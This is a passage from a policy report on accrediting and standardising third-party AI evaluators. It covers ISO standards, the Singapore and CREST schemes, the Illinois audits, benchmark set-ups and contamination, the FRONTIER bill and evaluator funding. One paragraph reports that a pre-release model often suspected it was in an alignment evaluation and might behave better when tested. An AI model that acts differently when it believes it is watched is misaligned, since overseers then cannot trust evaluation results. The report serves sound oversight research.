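2. A national accreditation body examined the certification body. In Britain this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which reads a certification body's procedures and staff records and watches its auditors at work.
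3. UKAS accredited BSI for this kind of certificate. BSI (2025) was the first body to get UKAS accreditation for the work, in November 2025, and it also holds accreditation from Dutch and American bodies.
4. BSI audited Sekuro and issued the certificate. A certification body must also come back for surveillance audits and can withdraw the certificate.

A customer who has never heard of BSI can therefore rely on UKAS's accreditation of it. National accreditation bodies also review one another, so a certificate from one country usually counts in others.

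The chain is shorter for a testing laboratory. UKAS accredits the laboratory under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and the laboratory tests the client's product and reports the result.

UKAS can establish that BSI audits companies in the way ISO/IEC 42006 requires. But if the standard sets the wrong requirements, every organisation in the chain can do its job properly and the customer will still learn little. Companies also pay the certification bodies that audit them, and those bodies pay for their accreditation. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told fathomai that there will always be doubts about impartiality when clients pay for their own audits, and he considers accreditors necessary for that reason.

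### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires

The extra rules that ISO/IEC (2025) set for certifying AI management systems are more specific than anything in the American laws:

- A certification body may not sell a certification client advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not do the client's internal audits either, even under another name. Its staff may teach public courses if they stick to generic material.
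- Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years' work in IT or data protection and at least one year related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of training, and at least ten days of auditing or three full audits in the past five years.
- The team as a whole must understand the client's technology and industry, since no one person is likely to know everything.
- The certification body may bring in individual outside experts but may not outsource the audit to another organisation.
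- If the client withholds confidential material and the team cannot do an adequate audit without it, the audit cannot go ahead.
- The certification body needs insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover.

The rule on withheld material would be worth copying into AI laws. A developer that refused to show its test logs would then get no report, rather than a clean report with a caveat that readers could easily miss.

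Other rules would do harm if a legislator applied them to all AI evaluators. A data protection officer with four years in the job and another year on AI projects could qualify after some training and practice audits, while a researcher who had spent three years only testing frontier models for dangerous abilities would be a year short of the required experience. The experience rule makes some sense for audits of company procedures, but it would be a strange way to choose people to test a model. The insurance rule could exclude small evaluators from work for the largest developers, because cover that suits a client with $10 million in turnover is unlikely to suit one with $20 billion.

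### Why a management certificate is weak evidence about a model

An auditor who certifies a management system checks that the company has assessed its risks, put people in charge of them, kept records and followed its own procedures. The developer in the earlier example, whose model solved 16% of the hacking tasks, could have held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate throughout because it followed its own procedures. The certificate would still have been accurate when outside testers got 30%. Similarly, a well-run factory can build a car that does badly in a crash. ISO/IEC recognise this limit by requiring every certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products.

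ISO/IEC 17025 is closer to what a legislator needs for a testing mandate. A laboratory must show that its staff are competent, its equipment works and its methods measure what they should. It must also estimate the uncertainty in its results and check them, for example by comparing them with another laboratory's. For the hacking test, the laboratory would have to justify using those 50 tasks as a measure of hacking ability and report the score's margin of error.

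This kind of accreditation is narrow. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the accounting firm KPMG covers security tests of IT products and systems under the National Cyber Security Centre's procedures, and specifies where KPMG may do them. The accreditation would be no use to a client who wanted to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

ISO/IEC 17025 does not require every laboratory to use the same test. A laboratory may develop its own if it can show that the test is valid. This is hard to show for AI, because a crash laboratory can check its sensors against a known force, but no one has a model with a known tendency to deceive. An accreditor could partly address this by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether applicants find it, although real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. An international standard that could help is still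 some way off. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (Enterprise Singapore, April 2026) announced a proposed standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, and called it the first international standard of its kind.

The right accreditation therefore depends on the mandate. Rules like those in ISO/IEC 42006 suit a compliance audit, and ISO/IEC 17025 suits testing. Meeting either set of requirements does not show that an evaluator can judge whether a developer's safety framework is good enough.

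### Schemes that accredit AI testers

Two schemes launched in 2026 accredit firms for testing AI systems, and neither waited for an international standard.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), announced its accreditation programme in May and named the first five firms on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. According to Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, the assessment covers a firm's testing competence, track record, ability to deliver and finances.

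The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes how assessors compare each testing service a firm says it offers with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The firm must also show a commitment to doing business in Singapore. The foundation charges no fees because it wants to keep entry easy for capable firms. Accreditation lasts 12 months, and to renew it a firm must meet the standard in force at that time.

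IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed that accreditation covers specific kinds of testing and does not mean a firm can test every AI system, as reported in AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). The foundation also warns clients that an assessment does not cover emergent risks, differences between the test and real use, problems that arise when the AI connects to other companies' systems, or later changes to the product.

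The narrow scope and yearly expiry are good features that other countries could easily copy. The business criteria would suit frontier evaluation less well. A grant-funded non-profit might struggle to prove that its finances are sustainable, and it would have little reason to promise business activity in Singapore. The programme is meant for companies that need a product tested, such as a customer service chatbot, and it provides no evidence that any of the five firms could assess catastrophic risk from a frontier model. It is also hard to tell how demanding the assessment is without knowing how many applicants failed.

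CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms, opened its Security Testing of AI accreditation in August 2026. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that CREST examines a firm's expertise, methods, tools and quality controls, and the evidence behind its conclusions. The firm must be able to test the whole system around a model, including the model's instructions, data sources, memory, plugins and any other software that acts on its output. An attacker might be able to get the customer database through a plugin without defeating the model itself.

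According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, firms that are not CREST members may apply, but every applicant must hold CREST's ordinary accreditation for penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission) or apply for it at the same time. This requirement is reasonable for security work, where many of the weaknesses are in ordinary software, but it would be pointless for a team that tests whether models deceive their users. CREST also developed the standard with its own members, many of whom already had the older accreditation, so the requirement is less of a burden for them than for outsiders.

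The names of CREST's accreditations are easy to confuse. In July, Simpson (2026) announced a separate CREST accreditation for firms that use AI in their own penetration testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists ten firms that hold it. A client who read "CREST-accredited for AI" on a website could easily hire a firm that is good at using AI but has never tested an AI system.

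Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme for auditors of frontier developers, which would let an organisation qualify for some audits before it was ready for the deepest ones. A designer could base the tiers on their four assurance levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). An applicant for AAL-1 would have to show that it can test a model through an interface and compare the results with the developer's documents. For AAL-2 it would also need to handle confidential logs securely and repeat the developer's own tests. AAL-3 would require enough staff to monitor a developer for years, and AAL-4 would require experts in verifying hardware.

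Tiers would help newcomers. An AAL-1 audit has an estimated price of $300,000 to $600,000, so two or three a year could support an evaluator with a budget of $1 million. But Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, so even the lowest tier would give evaluators access to companies whose models could do serious damage. An accreditor would therefore have to make sure that new organisations in that tier had experienced staff.

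### Whether it is too early to set entry rules

The UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance in its roadmap of September 2025, and had doubts about all of them:

- Professional certification or registration would show that individuals have the right skills. But training courses and qualifications have to exist first, and it is unclear where an AI assurance profession would end and data science or cybersecurity would begin.
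- Process certification would put a quality mark on a procedure, such as a test for bias. Apart from the cost and delay, evaluators combine procedures differently for each client. A certificate could also suggest that experts agree on best practice when they do not, and it would make a procedure harder to update.
- Accreditation would show that a firm is competent, and could help it win business abroad. But there were few standards to accredit firms against, and their services varied too much for one general set of requirements.

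The UK government preferred the professional route in the near term but thought an official regulator for the profession would be premature. It promised to bring together a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assurance work requires, and a study of the information evaluators need from clients. Certification or registration would come later, possibly starting with auditors.

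Its objections to process certification are convincing, because the methods are changing quickly. The case for starting with individuals is weaker. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the government found that people who audit a company's governance need different skills from those who assess its technology, and ISO/IEC 42006 assumes that no one person will have them all. A client could not tell from a register of qualified individuals whether a firm had put the right ones together, or given them enough time and computing power.

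CREST and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation now accredit firms for testing AI, and UKAS has begun accrediting bodies that certify AI management systems. Before the roadmap came out, no organisation that issued certificates of competence in AI assurance had UKAS accreditation. UKAS accredited BSI eleven weeks later. Six other certification bodies in its first group were close to finishing, and 12 more were applying. The government's doubt about one general set of requirements still looks right, since CREST, UKAS and the foundation all accredit firms only for particular kinds of work.

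People who work in AI assurance have mixed feelings about making it a profession. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and experts for *Going pro?*, a joint study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, a good grasp of the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and how to apply it. Many wanted accreditation or certification, but they disagreed about who should grant it, and some feared that certificates would not make the work consistent enough to be more effective. Some also found that standards restrict what an assessment can look at.

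Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and people who work in assurance have a stake in its status. The disagreements are still useful evidence, because a legislator who set a single exam now would have to settle questions that practitioners have not. Groves and colleagues recommend certifying people separately for different specialisms. Singapore applies much the same idea to firms through its narrow accreditations.

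The Business Software Alliance (2026) argued for waiting in a letter opposing California's SB 813. Its members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY. The Alliance argues that California is creating official evaluators before deciding which uses of AI need them or what an audit should cover, and that an early scheme could favour particular methods and benchmarks. It also objects that the bill would not require applicants to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. The Alliance would rather build on international standards, and have companies manage their own risks and assess the impact of their own systems.

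The first point is a good one, because a state can hardly test an evaluator's competence before it knows what the evaluator will do. The others are harder to reconcile. If California required a record of similar audits and validated methods now, it would favour the established firms and methods that the Alliance worries about. Existing international standards mostly concern management, and the one for testing generative AI was only a proposal in April. A company may learn a lot from assessing its own impact, but no outsider has checked that assessment.

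The letter also includes no test for when the field has matured. Databricks, another member of the Alliance, had already made the same objection to NTIA by March 2024, and without a test, companies could still make it in 2030. One reasonable test is whether qualified evaluators who see the same evidence usually reach the same conclusion. Compliance audits may pass it soon, but verdicts on adequacy are far from passing.

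### The Illinois deadline

Illinois's first audits of AI developers are due from January 2028, whether or not there is a profession to do them. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out that the law requires "demonstrated competence" but has no licence, register or board to back this requirement. Large accounting firms know how to audit a company against written rules but would need to add knowledge of frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that knowledge, but they mostly test models and do not sign opinions on compliance. The two authors founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from the profession they call for.

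They write that many specialist evaluators have research relationships with developers, but they go too far in saying that the law forbids this. The law bans financial interests, and a research agreement without money need not create one. It is less clear whether $400,000 of free tokens would count as a financial interest, and it would be useful for the state to clarify this before 2028.

Malackowski and Malackowski think it is normal for measurement to come first and for a profession to grow up around it, as happened with electrical safety. When Underwriters Laboratories opened in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, there was no established profession of electrical safety testers. Their other main example, the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934, fits less well. New York had been certifying public accountants since 1896, so there were already accountants to do the work when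 Congress required companies to have their accounts audited.

Trade groups such as NetChoice opposed the Illinois audits as premature. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, that the requirement will create expertise, and that checking a developer against its own framework is a modest task. The last point is the strongest, because such a check avoids the questions on which evaluators disagree most. The claim about expertise is a prediction. Soder and Oueslati (2025) made the same one about Europe in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, arguing that a firm requirement would give new evaluators the confidence to enter the market. Neither paper gives figures for how many would enter.

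A rough calculation suggests that Illinois needs few auditors. If the law covers ten developers and each audit takes eight people three months, the audits require 240 months of work, or 20 people working full-time for a year. If all ten audits fall in the same three months, they require 80 people. The UK government estimates that AI assurance already employs 12,500 people in Britain. The shortage is of people who understand frontier models and have no stake in the company they would audit. When a developer hires a good evaluator or invests alongside one, that evaluator may become harder to use as an independent auditor of that developer.

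There is probably not enough time to build a full accreditation chain first. UKAS first accredited a body to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 about two years after the standard was published in late 2023, and nobody has yet written an equivalent standard for frontier safety audits. Singapore accredited five firms five months after announcing its programme, but it was working from existing guidelines and chose narrow tasks. An Illinois scheme for compliance audits alone could perhaps be ready by 2028 if someone started now.

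In the meantime, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security could take the simpler step of publishing non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, as NYU Stern suggests. The guidance could ask auditors to publish each team's qualifications, its previous work for AI developers and the names of any technical experts it hired. It should let an accounting firm and a specialist evaluator work together. Copying ISO/IEC 42006's ban on outsourcing would rule out one of the most plausible ways to get both kinds of expertise in time.

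Legislators elsewhere can write a transition into the law. Audits could begin with registration and those disclosures while an accreditor develops a scope for compliance work that expires every 12 months, as in Singapore. Accreditation would become compulsory only once five unrelated evaluators held it, so a developer with conflicts of interest at two of them could still choose among three. If the number fell below five, registration would again be enough. It might take years for five evaluators to be accredited for adequacy assessments. These rules need not apply to evaluators whose work no law requires, so a university group with a new way of testing models could publish its results without asking permission.

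## Writing standards that do not freeze methods

Accreditors and regulators need a written standard to judge evaluators against. It can cover the evaluator's conduct, the contents of its report, the result it must show or the method it uses. Legislators can freeze the method by accident, for example by naming a benchmark in a law.

### One requirement in four forms

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether new models would help people carry out cyberattacks. It could write the requirement in any of these ways:

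| Kind of standard | The requirement | When models change | Comparing evaluators | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | "The evaluator must have no financial interest in the developer, and must choose its own tests and write its own conclusions." | Stays valid | Shows whether they worked on similar terms | An honest evaluator can still run a useless test |
| Reporting | "The report must give the model version, tasks, tools, number of attempts, token budget and margin of error." | Stays valid, but the list needs new items now and then | Readers can see why two scores differ, but often cannot correct for it | A full description of a bad test satisfies it |
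| Result | "The evaluator must establish whether the model raises a novice's chance of breaking into a small company's network by more than ten percentage points." | Stays valid while people care about that harm | Verdicts are comparable if evaluators read the terms in the same way | Proof may cost too much |
| Method | "The evaluator must run the 50 tasks in Annex A once each, with the tools in Annex B, and report the percentage solved." | Goes out of date | Scores are directly comparable | Every evaluator can be wrong in the same way |

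The reporting rule needs updating less often than the method rule and does less damage when it is outdated. A reporting list written when models worked alone would omit the number of copies working together on an attack, but an evaluator could still report that number without breaking the rule.

The result rule looks like the best of the four because it covers what the regulator wants to know and leaves the method open, but applying it can require a large trial. Suppose 20 novices attempt the break-in without the model and two succeed, while five out of another 20 succeed with its help. The increase is 15 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to 38, so the evaluator cannot say whether the true increase is above ten points. At the same success rates, it would need more than 400 people in each group to be confident that it is.

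A result standard therefore has to state how sure the evaluator must be and whether the developer or the regulator has the burden of proof. This small trial would count against the model if the developer had to show that the increase is below ten points, but the model would pass if the regulator had to show that it is above ten.

### How quickly fixed tests go out of date

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and frontier models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's verification of that result.

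Regulators cannot easily keep up with that. The federal FRONTIER bill would give officials 180 days to write their first rules. An agency that took that long to write a rule requiring ARC-AGI-3, starting on the day the test came out, would have finished in September, about two months before GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, and a test of hacking might stay useful for more or less time. GPT-6.2 Astra also used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with the standard set-up, so the test can still distinguish between some models.

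A test can also go out of date because models have seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real bugs in software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the models the company examined could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for certain tasks, a sign that all of them had seen some of the test in training. Models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test, so it stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same.

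Writing a test into law would probably make this worse. Once Annex A is public, people will discuss its 50 tasks online and the text will end up in training data, even if no developer intends to cheat. The regulator could keep the tasks secret, but then outside scientists could not check whether they were any good. A reasonable compromise is to keep the tasks secret while in use and publish them afterwards.

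Some models also suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test might behave better. The figure doesn't show how often the model acted on this suspicion, and it covers alignment tests, not tests of hacking ability. Still, models can presumably recognise a famous test with fixed wording more easily than a newly written one.

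### What happens when everyone chooses their own method

Developers already have the freedom that a method standard would take away, and their scores are hard to compare as a result. Benjamin Arnav, who wrote OpenAI's post about SWE-bench Verified, went through developers' published methods for *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* (2026). The test has 500 tasks, and the set-up kept changing:

- Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks, with a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It averaged Opus 4.5's results over five trials and Opus 4.6's over 25, this time with reasoning on, and then went back to five trials for Opus 4.7.
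- OpenAI used 477 of the tasks from o3-mini onwards and averaged that model's results over four trials.
- Google gave few details for Gemini 2.5. It averaged Gemini 3's results over ten trials and seems to have used all the tasks.

Of these differences, leaving out tasks matters more than the number of trials because it can push a score up or down. Averaging over 25 trials instead of five only makes the score more precise. A model that solves 400 of OpenAI's 477 tasks scores 84%, but on all 500 it could score anything from 80% to 85%, depending on how it does on the other 23. A lead of a point or two over a rival could come entirely from leaving out those tasks.

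Voting matters most. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI had o1 answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, while for o3 it used eight answers. Voting can raise a score even though the model is no better at mathematics. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its chance of scoring the point rises from 60% with a single attempt to about 71% with eight votes and about 95% with 64, assuming a coin toss settles ties.

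In a more recent example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That was almost nine points more than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the same set-up. Astra's 100% came from a different set-up, so comparing it with Fable's 79% would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's model was well ahead.

Arnav doesn't accuse the developers of cheating. The weeks before a release are chaotic, and if a fault spoils three trials out of ten, a company that wants to launch may report fewer. A developer also has a case for using its own tools, because it may have trained its model to work with them. Arnav proposes that a third party run each model with the developer's tools and with a standard set-up, and publish both scores. This makes particular sense for a test of cyberattacks, since attackers will use whatever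 tools work best.

### Reporting standards

A good reporting standard recovers some of what is lost when developers choose their own tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It sets out what developers should disclose about what a test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions, but it still lets them pick the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM to compare the reports on several recent models, which shows that outsiders can apply such a standard without the developer's help.

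Canada's industry department, ISED, similarly says in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that an evaluator's report should contain enough information for readers to interpret the results, judge the quality and limits of the test and, where feasible, repeat it.

Neither checklist makes two different tests comparable. A reader told that one score comes from eight votes and another from 64 can avoid comparing them, but cannot convert one into the other. A regulator could fix much of this problem by requiring evaluators to publish the outcome of every attempt at every task, or at least submit it to the regulator. The regulator could then recalculate two developers' SWE-bench scores using only the tasks both had run and the same number of votes.

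Official bodies have mostly avoided fixing methods so far. NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* proposes a high-level framework to help people design their own tests. NIST does not expect to prescribe methods, because they are changing so much. In July 2026, the international network of government institutes completed its first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026), which UK AISI hopes will make evaluations easier to compare. UK AISI reports that the network's members had already agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start and that others should in principle be able to repeat the work, but they had not settled how flexible a report template should be.

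### AEF-1, a standard for conduct

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. It consists of a standard and a checklist covering the terms on which an evaluator works, so a new kind of model or test does not make it obsolete.

METR uses the checklist in its reports, including its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 and its November assessment of Anthropic. Bak-Coleman uses both to show how little some of the answers reveal. One question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. For the Anthropic assessment METR answered "No", although one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer was correct, and Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures in the assessment. But another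 evaluator could give the same answer without disclosing such talks. The checklist in the May report also didn't show that someone credited in the report had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies it covered.

The scientific journal *PNAS* treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. An engineer who left OpenAI ten months ago would have nothing to declare under the AEF-1 question, but would have to declare the job under a similar rule. One more line would extend the rule to pending job offers.

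Another gap is that Clause 2.2 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not bar a rival developer from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not by itself rule out the assessment work. There is no sign that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

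Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and cites almost nothing from outside AI, while the medical journal editors' policy on conflicts of interest takes about a page. The length hardly matters, but the point about borrowing from other fields is a good one. A job offer can influence an AI evaluator much as it does a medical researcher, so a regulator can copy conflict-of-interest rules that other fields have used for years. The regulator can make these rules strict from the start because they leave evaluators free to change their tests. Strict rules can still reduce the number of evaluators, which is a separate problem.

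The Forum's open letter of September 2026 goes further for evaluators who work inside a developer. It calls on companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ, and on evaluators to be open about their methods, access and terms of work. The letter has more than 200 signatories, according to Transluce. Publishing disagreements takes little effort and helps show how much the choice of method matters. If one evaluator finds that a model can break into a network and another finds that it can't, readers should at least know that both tested it.

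### A common procedure: the Carnegie Mellon framework

A standard can also fix the order of work and the questions evaluators ask, and leave the technical tests open. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built a prototype of this kind at Carnegie Mellon University. It has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to build the system to monitoring it in use
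- interview questions for each group involved, including managers, developers, users and the people the system affects
- a "maturity matrix", which is a scoring guide that sets out good practice at each stage and covers both how people built the system and how well it works
- a report template based on accounting, with recommendations for improvement.

The team first used the framework on two real systems: a tool that tags business documents at a large private company, and one that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers then interviewed six experts with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound and comprehensive, works in different kinds of organisation and finds problems specific to each system. They also found that assessors need some flexibility in how they apply it, and that the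 timing of the assessment within a system's life matters.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Neither tool resembles a frontier model, and the people who designed the framework also ran both trials. The six experts were judging how useful the framework looked. No second team assessed the same system, so nobody knows whether two evaluators would give it similar scores, which is what a regulator would most want from a common procedure. Kim and colleagues did not try to show that better processes lead to better systems, and they say that establishing the framework's value will take larger and longer studies.

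For now, an evaluator could sensibly borrow the interview questions and the report template, but it would be too early for a law to require a minimum score on the matrix. An evaluator that recommends improvements and returns a year later to assess them is partly judging its own advice, so a regulator might want a different evaluator for the second visit.

### FRONTIER's rule: propose your own methods and keep them current

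The FRONTIER bill leaves the choice of methods to the evaluators, but makes each of them get its choice approved. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the process for an IVO would work like this:

1. The applicant submits a plan with the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The plan must also explain how the applicant will keep them up to date as frontier models and their developers change.
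2. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security decides whether every element of the plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses have acceptable safeguards against catastrophe. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise.
3. The IVO follows its plan. It loses its licence if it departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
4. It also loses its licence if the Under Secretary finds that changes in technology have made its methods obsolete.

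This has advantages over a method standard. Congress does not have to name a benchmark, two IVOs can test for the same danger in different ways, and an IVO that keeps using an easy old test risks its business.

But this standard would be hard for the regulator to apply. The Under Secretary would have to judge whether an unfamiliar test for, say, deception measures what the applicant thinks it does, and researchers themselves disagree about that. Taken literally, "adequate to ensure" is impossible to meet, because no test can ensure that a model is safe. Depending on how cautious they are, officials could reject everyone or approve any plan that reads well. Expert panels would help, but in such a small field the people who best understand a method may well work for the applicant, one of its rivals or a developer. A more realistic standard would require the applicant to show that its methods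 find known problems at least as often as the methods already in use.

The bill also gives an IVO reasons to avoid experiments. Adding a new test to the approved ones is fairly safe, but replacing one is riskier because the Under Secretary might decide that the change impaired the IVO's work. An IVO can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be unsafe, and it could defend itself more easily if it had used the methods in its plan. Suppose it earns $10 million a year from licensed work and thinks switching to a better test carries a 3% risk of losing the licence. Its expected loss would be $300,000 for every year of income at stake, while most of the benefit would go to the public. The bill does not require the licensing rules to include a procedure for amending a plan, although the Under Secretary could add one.

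The obsolescence rule has the opposite effect, but may be too harsh to use. If three of the four licensed IVOs relied on the same cyber test and a new model made it worthless, the Under Secretary would have to revoke three licences, leaving most of the largest developers without an evaluator, and would be tempted to decide that the test still had some value. It would be better to suspend only the affected part of each licence and give the IVOs, for example, 90 days to propose a replacement test.

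Assessments are also harder to compare, since each IVO has its own plan. But the bill directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, and these could include a small common test alongside the IVO's own methods.

### Review dates, expiry clauses and permitted deviations

A small common test is a method standard, so it needs a way to change. Euro NCAP, which has published car crash ratings since 1997, is a good precedent. It has updated its tests repeatedly. As Arnav points out, it documents the changes and tells the public not to compare ratings from different periods. Its job is easier than an AI evaluator's in one respect, because publishing the details of a crash test does not change how hard the barrier is.

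The mildest safeguard is a review date. FRONTIER would require the Under Secretary to review the rules for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year, but not the rules for IVOs. A busy official can still hold the review and leave an old test in force.

With an expiry clause, the test lapses unless the regulator renews it, so an old test cannot stay in force through neglect. An understaffed agency could end up with no common test. That would be tolerable if the conduct, reporting and result standards stayed in force, because evaluators would still have to answer the question about cyberattacks with their own tests.

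A fixed expiry date alone would be too slow. If a rule had adopted ARC-AGI-3 at its launch with a 12-month expiry, the test would have stayed in force until March 2027, four months after the first perfect score. The clause could also end the test when any model solves 90% of it or when someone shows that models have seen the tasks. It has to specify whose set-up counts, because GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90% only on the adapted set-up. For a test of dangerous abilities, the highest score on any set-up is the better trigger, because an attacker can also adapt the tools.

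Between updates, evaluators need a way to depart from the test. A permitted-deviation rule tells them to follow the method or justify a better one. For the cyber requirement, it might read:

> The evaluator shall run the common test. It may use a different test instead if, before seeing any results, it files a written explanation of why that test is better. The first time it does so, it shall run both tests on the same model and publish both scores.

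The explanation has to come first because an evaluator that has seen the results could choose whichever test makes its client look good. Running both tests once on the same model keeps results comparable over time. Suppose a model solves 90% of the old tasks and 30% of the harder new ones, and the next model solves 50% of the new ones. Without the overlap, readers would see a drop from 90% to 50% and might think the newer model was less dangerous, when the score on the new tasks had risen from 30% to 50%.

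Accredited laboratories already have a similar freedom under ISO/IEC 17025. Assessors at Carnegie Mellon needed room to adapt even a framework that their own team had designed, which also lends a little support to this approach.

The rule could go wrong if a developer pressed the evaluator it pays to switch to an easier test. Publishing the explanation and both scores would make that fairly obvious. A regulator could also refuse any deviation that lowers the chance of finding a danger. But it should not require approval in advance, because a small evaluator with a better idea might wait months for an answer while a large one carried on with the common test. A short public filing, which the regulator can challenge later, takes the evaluator a day or two to write and lets rivals see the new method and point out its mistakes.

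## Deciding who chooses and pays the evaluator

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the promise is voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules. Even so, each company is free to pick its own auditor and negotiate the fee and the scope of the audit.

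Choosing an evaluator and paying it are separate decisions. Anthropic chose both Accenture and METR, but it pays only Accenture. According to the Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. But banks cannot choose their examiners, even when they pay for their own supervision through fees, as national banks in the United States do.

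| Arrangement | Who chooses | Whose money | Best case for it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer picks and pays | Developer | Developer's | Fast, and the evaluator suits the model | The evaluator avoids upsetting its client |
| Developer pays, neutral body assigns | Neutral body | Developer's | A developer cannot replace an evaluator for a bad report | The wrong specialist gets the job |
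| Pooled levy | The fund | All developers' | Steady income, with no payment from the company under review | Large contributors influence the fund |
| Public money | Government | Taxpayers' | No commercial stake in the result | Political pressure and uncompetitive salaries |
| Philanthropy | Usually the developer, which controls access | Donors' | Pays for new methods that have no buyers yet | Donors have interests too, and can leave |

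### Letting the developer choose

A developer often knows best where its model might be dangerous. If an early version is unusually good at virology, the developer can call in SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, instead of a firm that mostly tests chatbots. The developer can also choose an evaluator quickly. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days, so an official who took a month to name an evaluator could use up all of that time.

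Companies also have a good security reason to vet outside evaluators, since a leak could help a rival or a criminal. Anthropic, for example, has given six METR staff office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as its own risk team.

A neutral body could deal with some of this by assigning an evaluator for a whole year, before anyone knows which models will be ready, and an accreditor could check the evaluator's security in advance. The neutral body would find it harder to choose the right specialist.

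Evaluators may become reluctant to upset developers who can choose whether to hire them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the American energy company Enron. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed in 2001. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The consulting gave Andersen more to lose by speaking up, and meant that it was auditing work it had helped to design. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services an auditor can sell to a client, but companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

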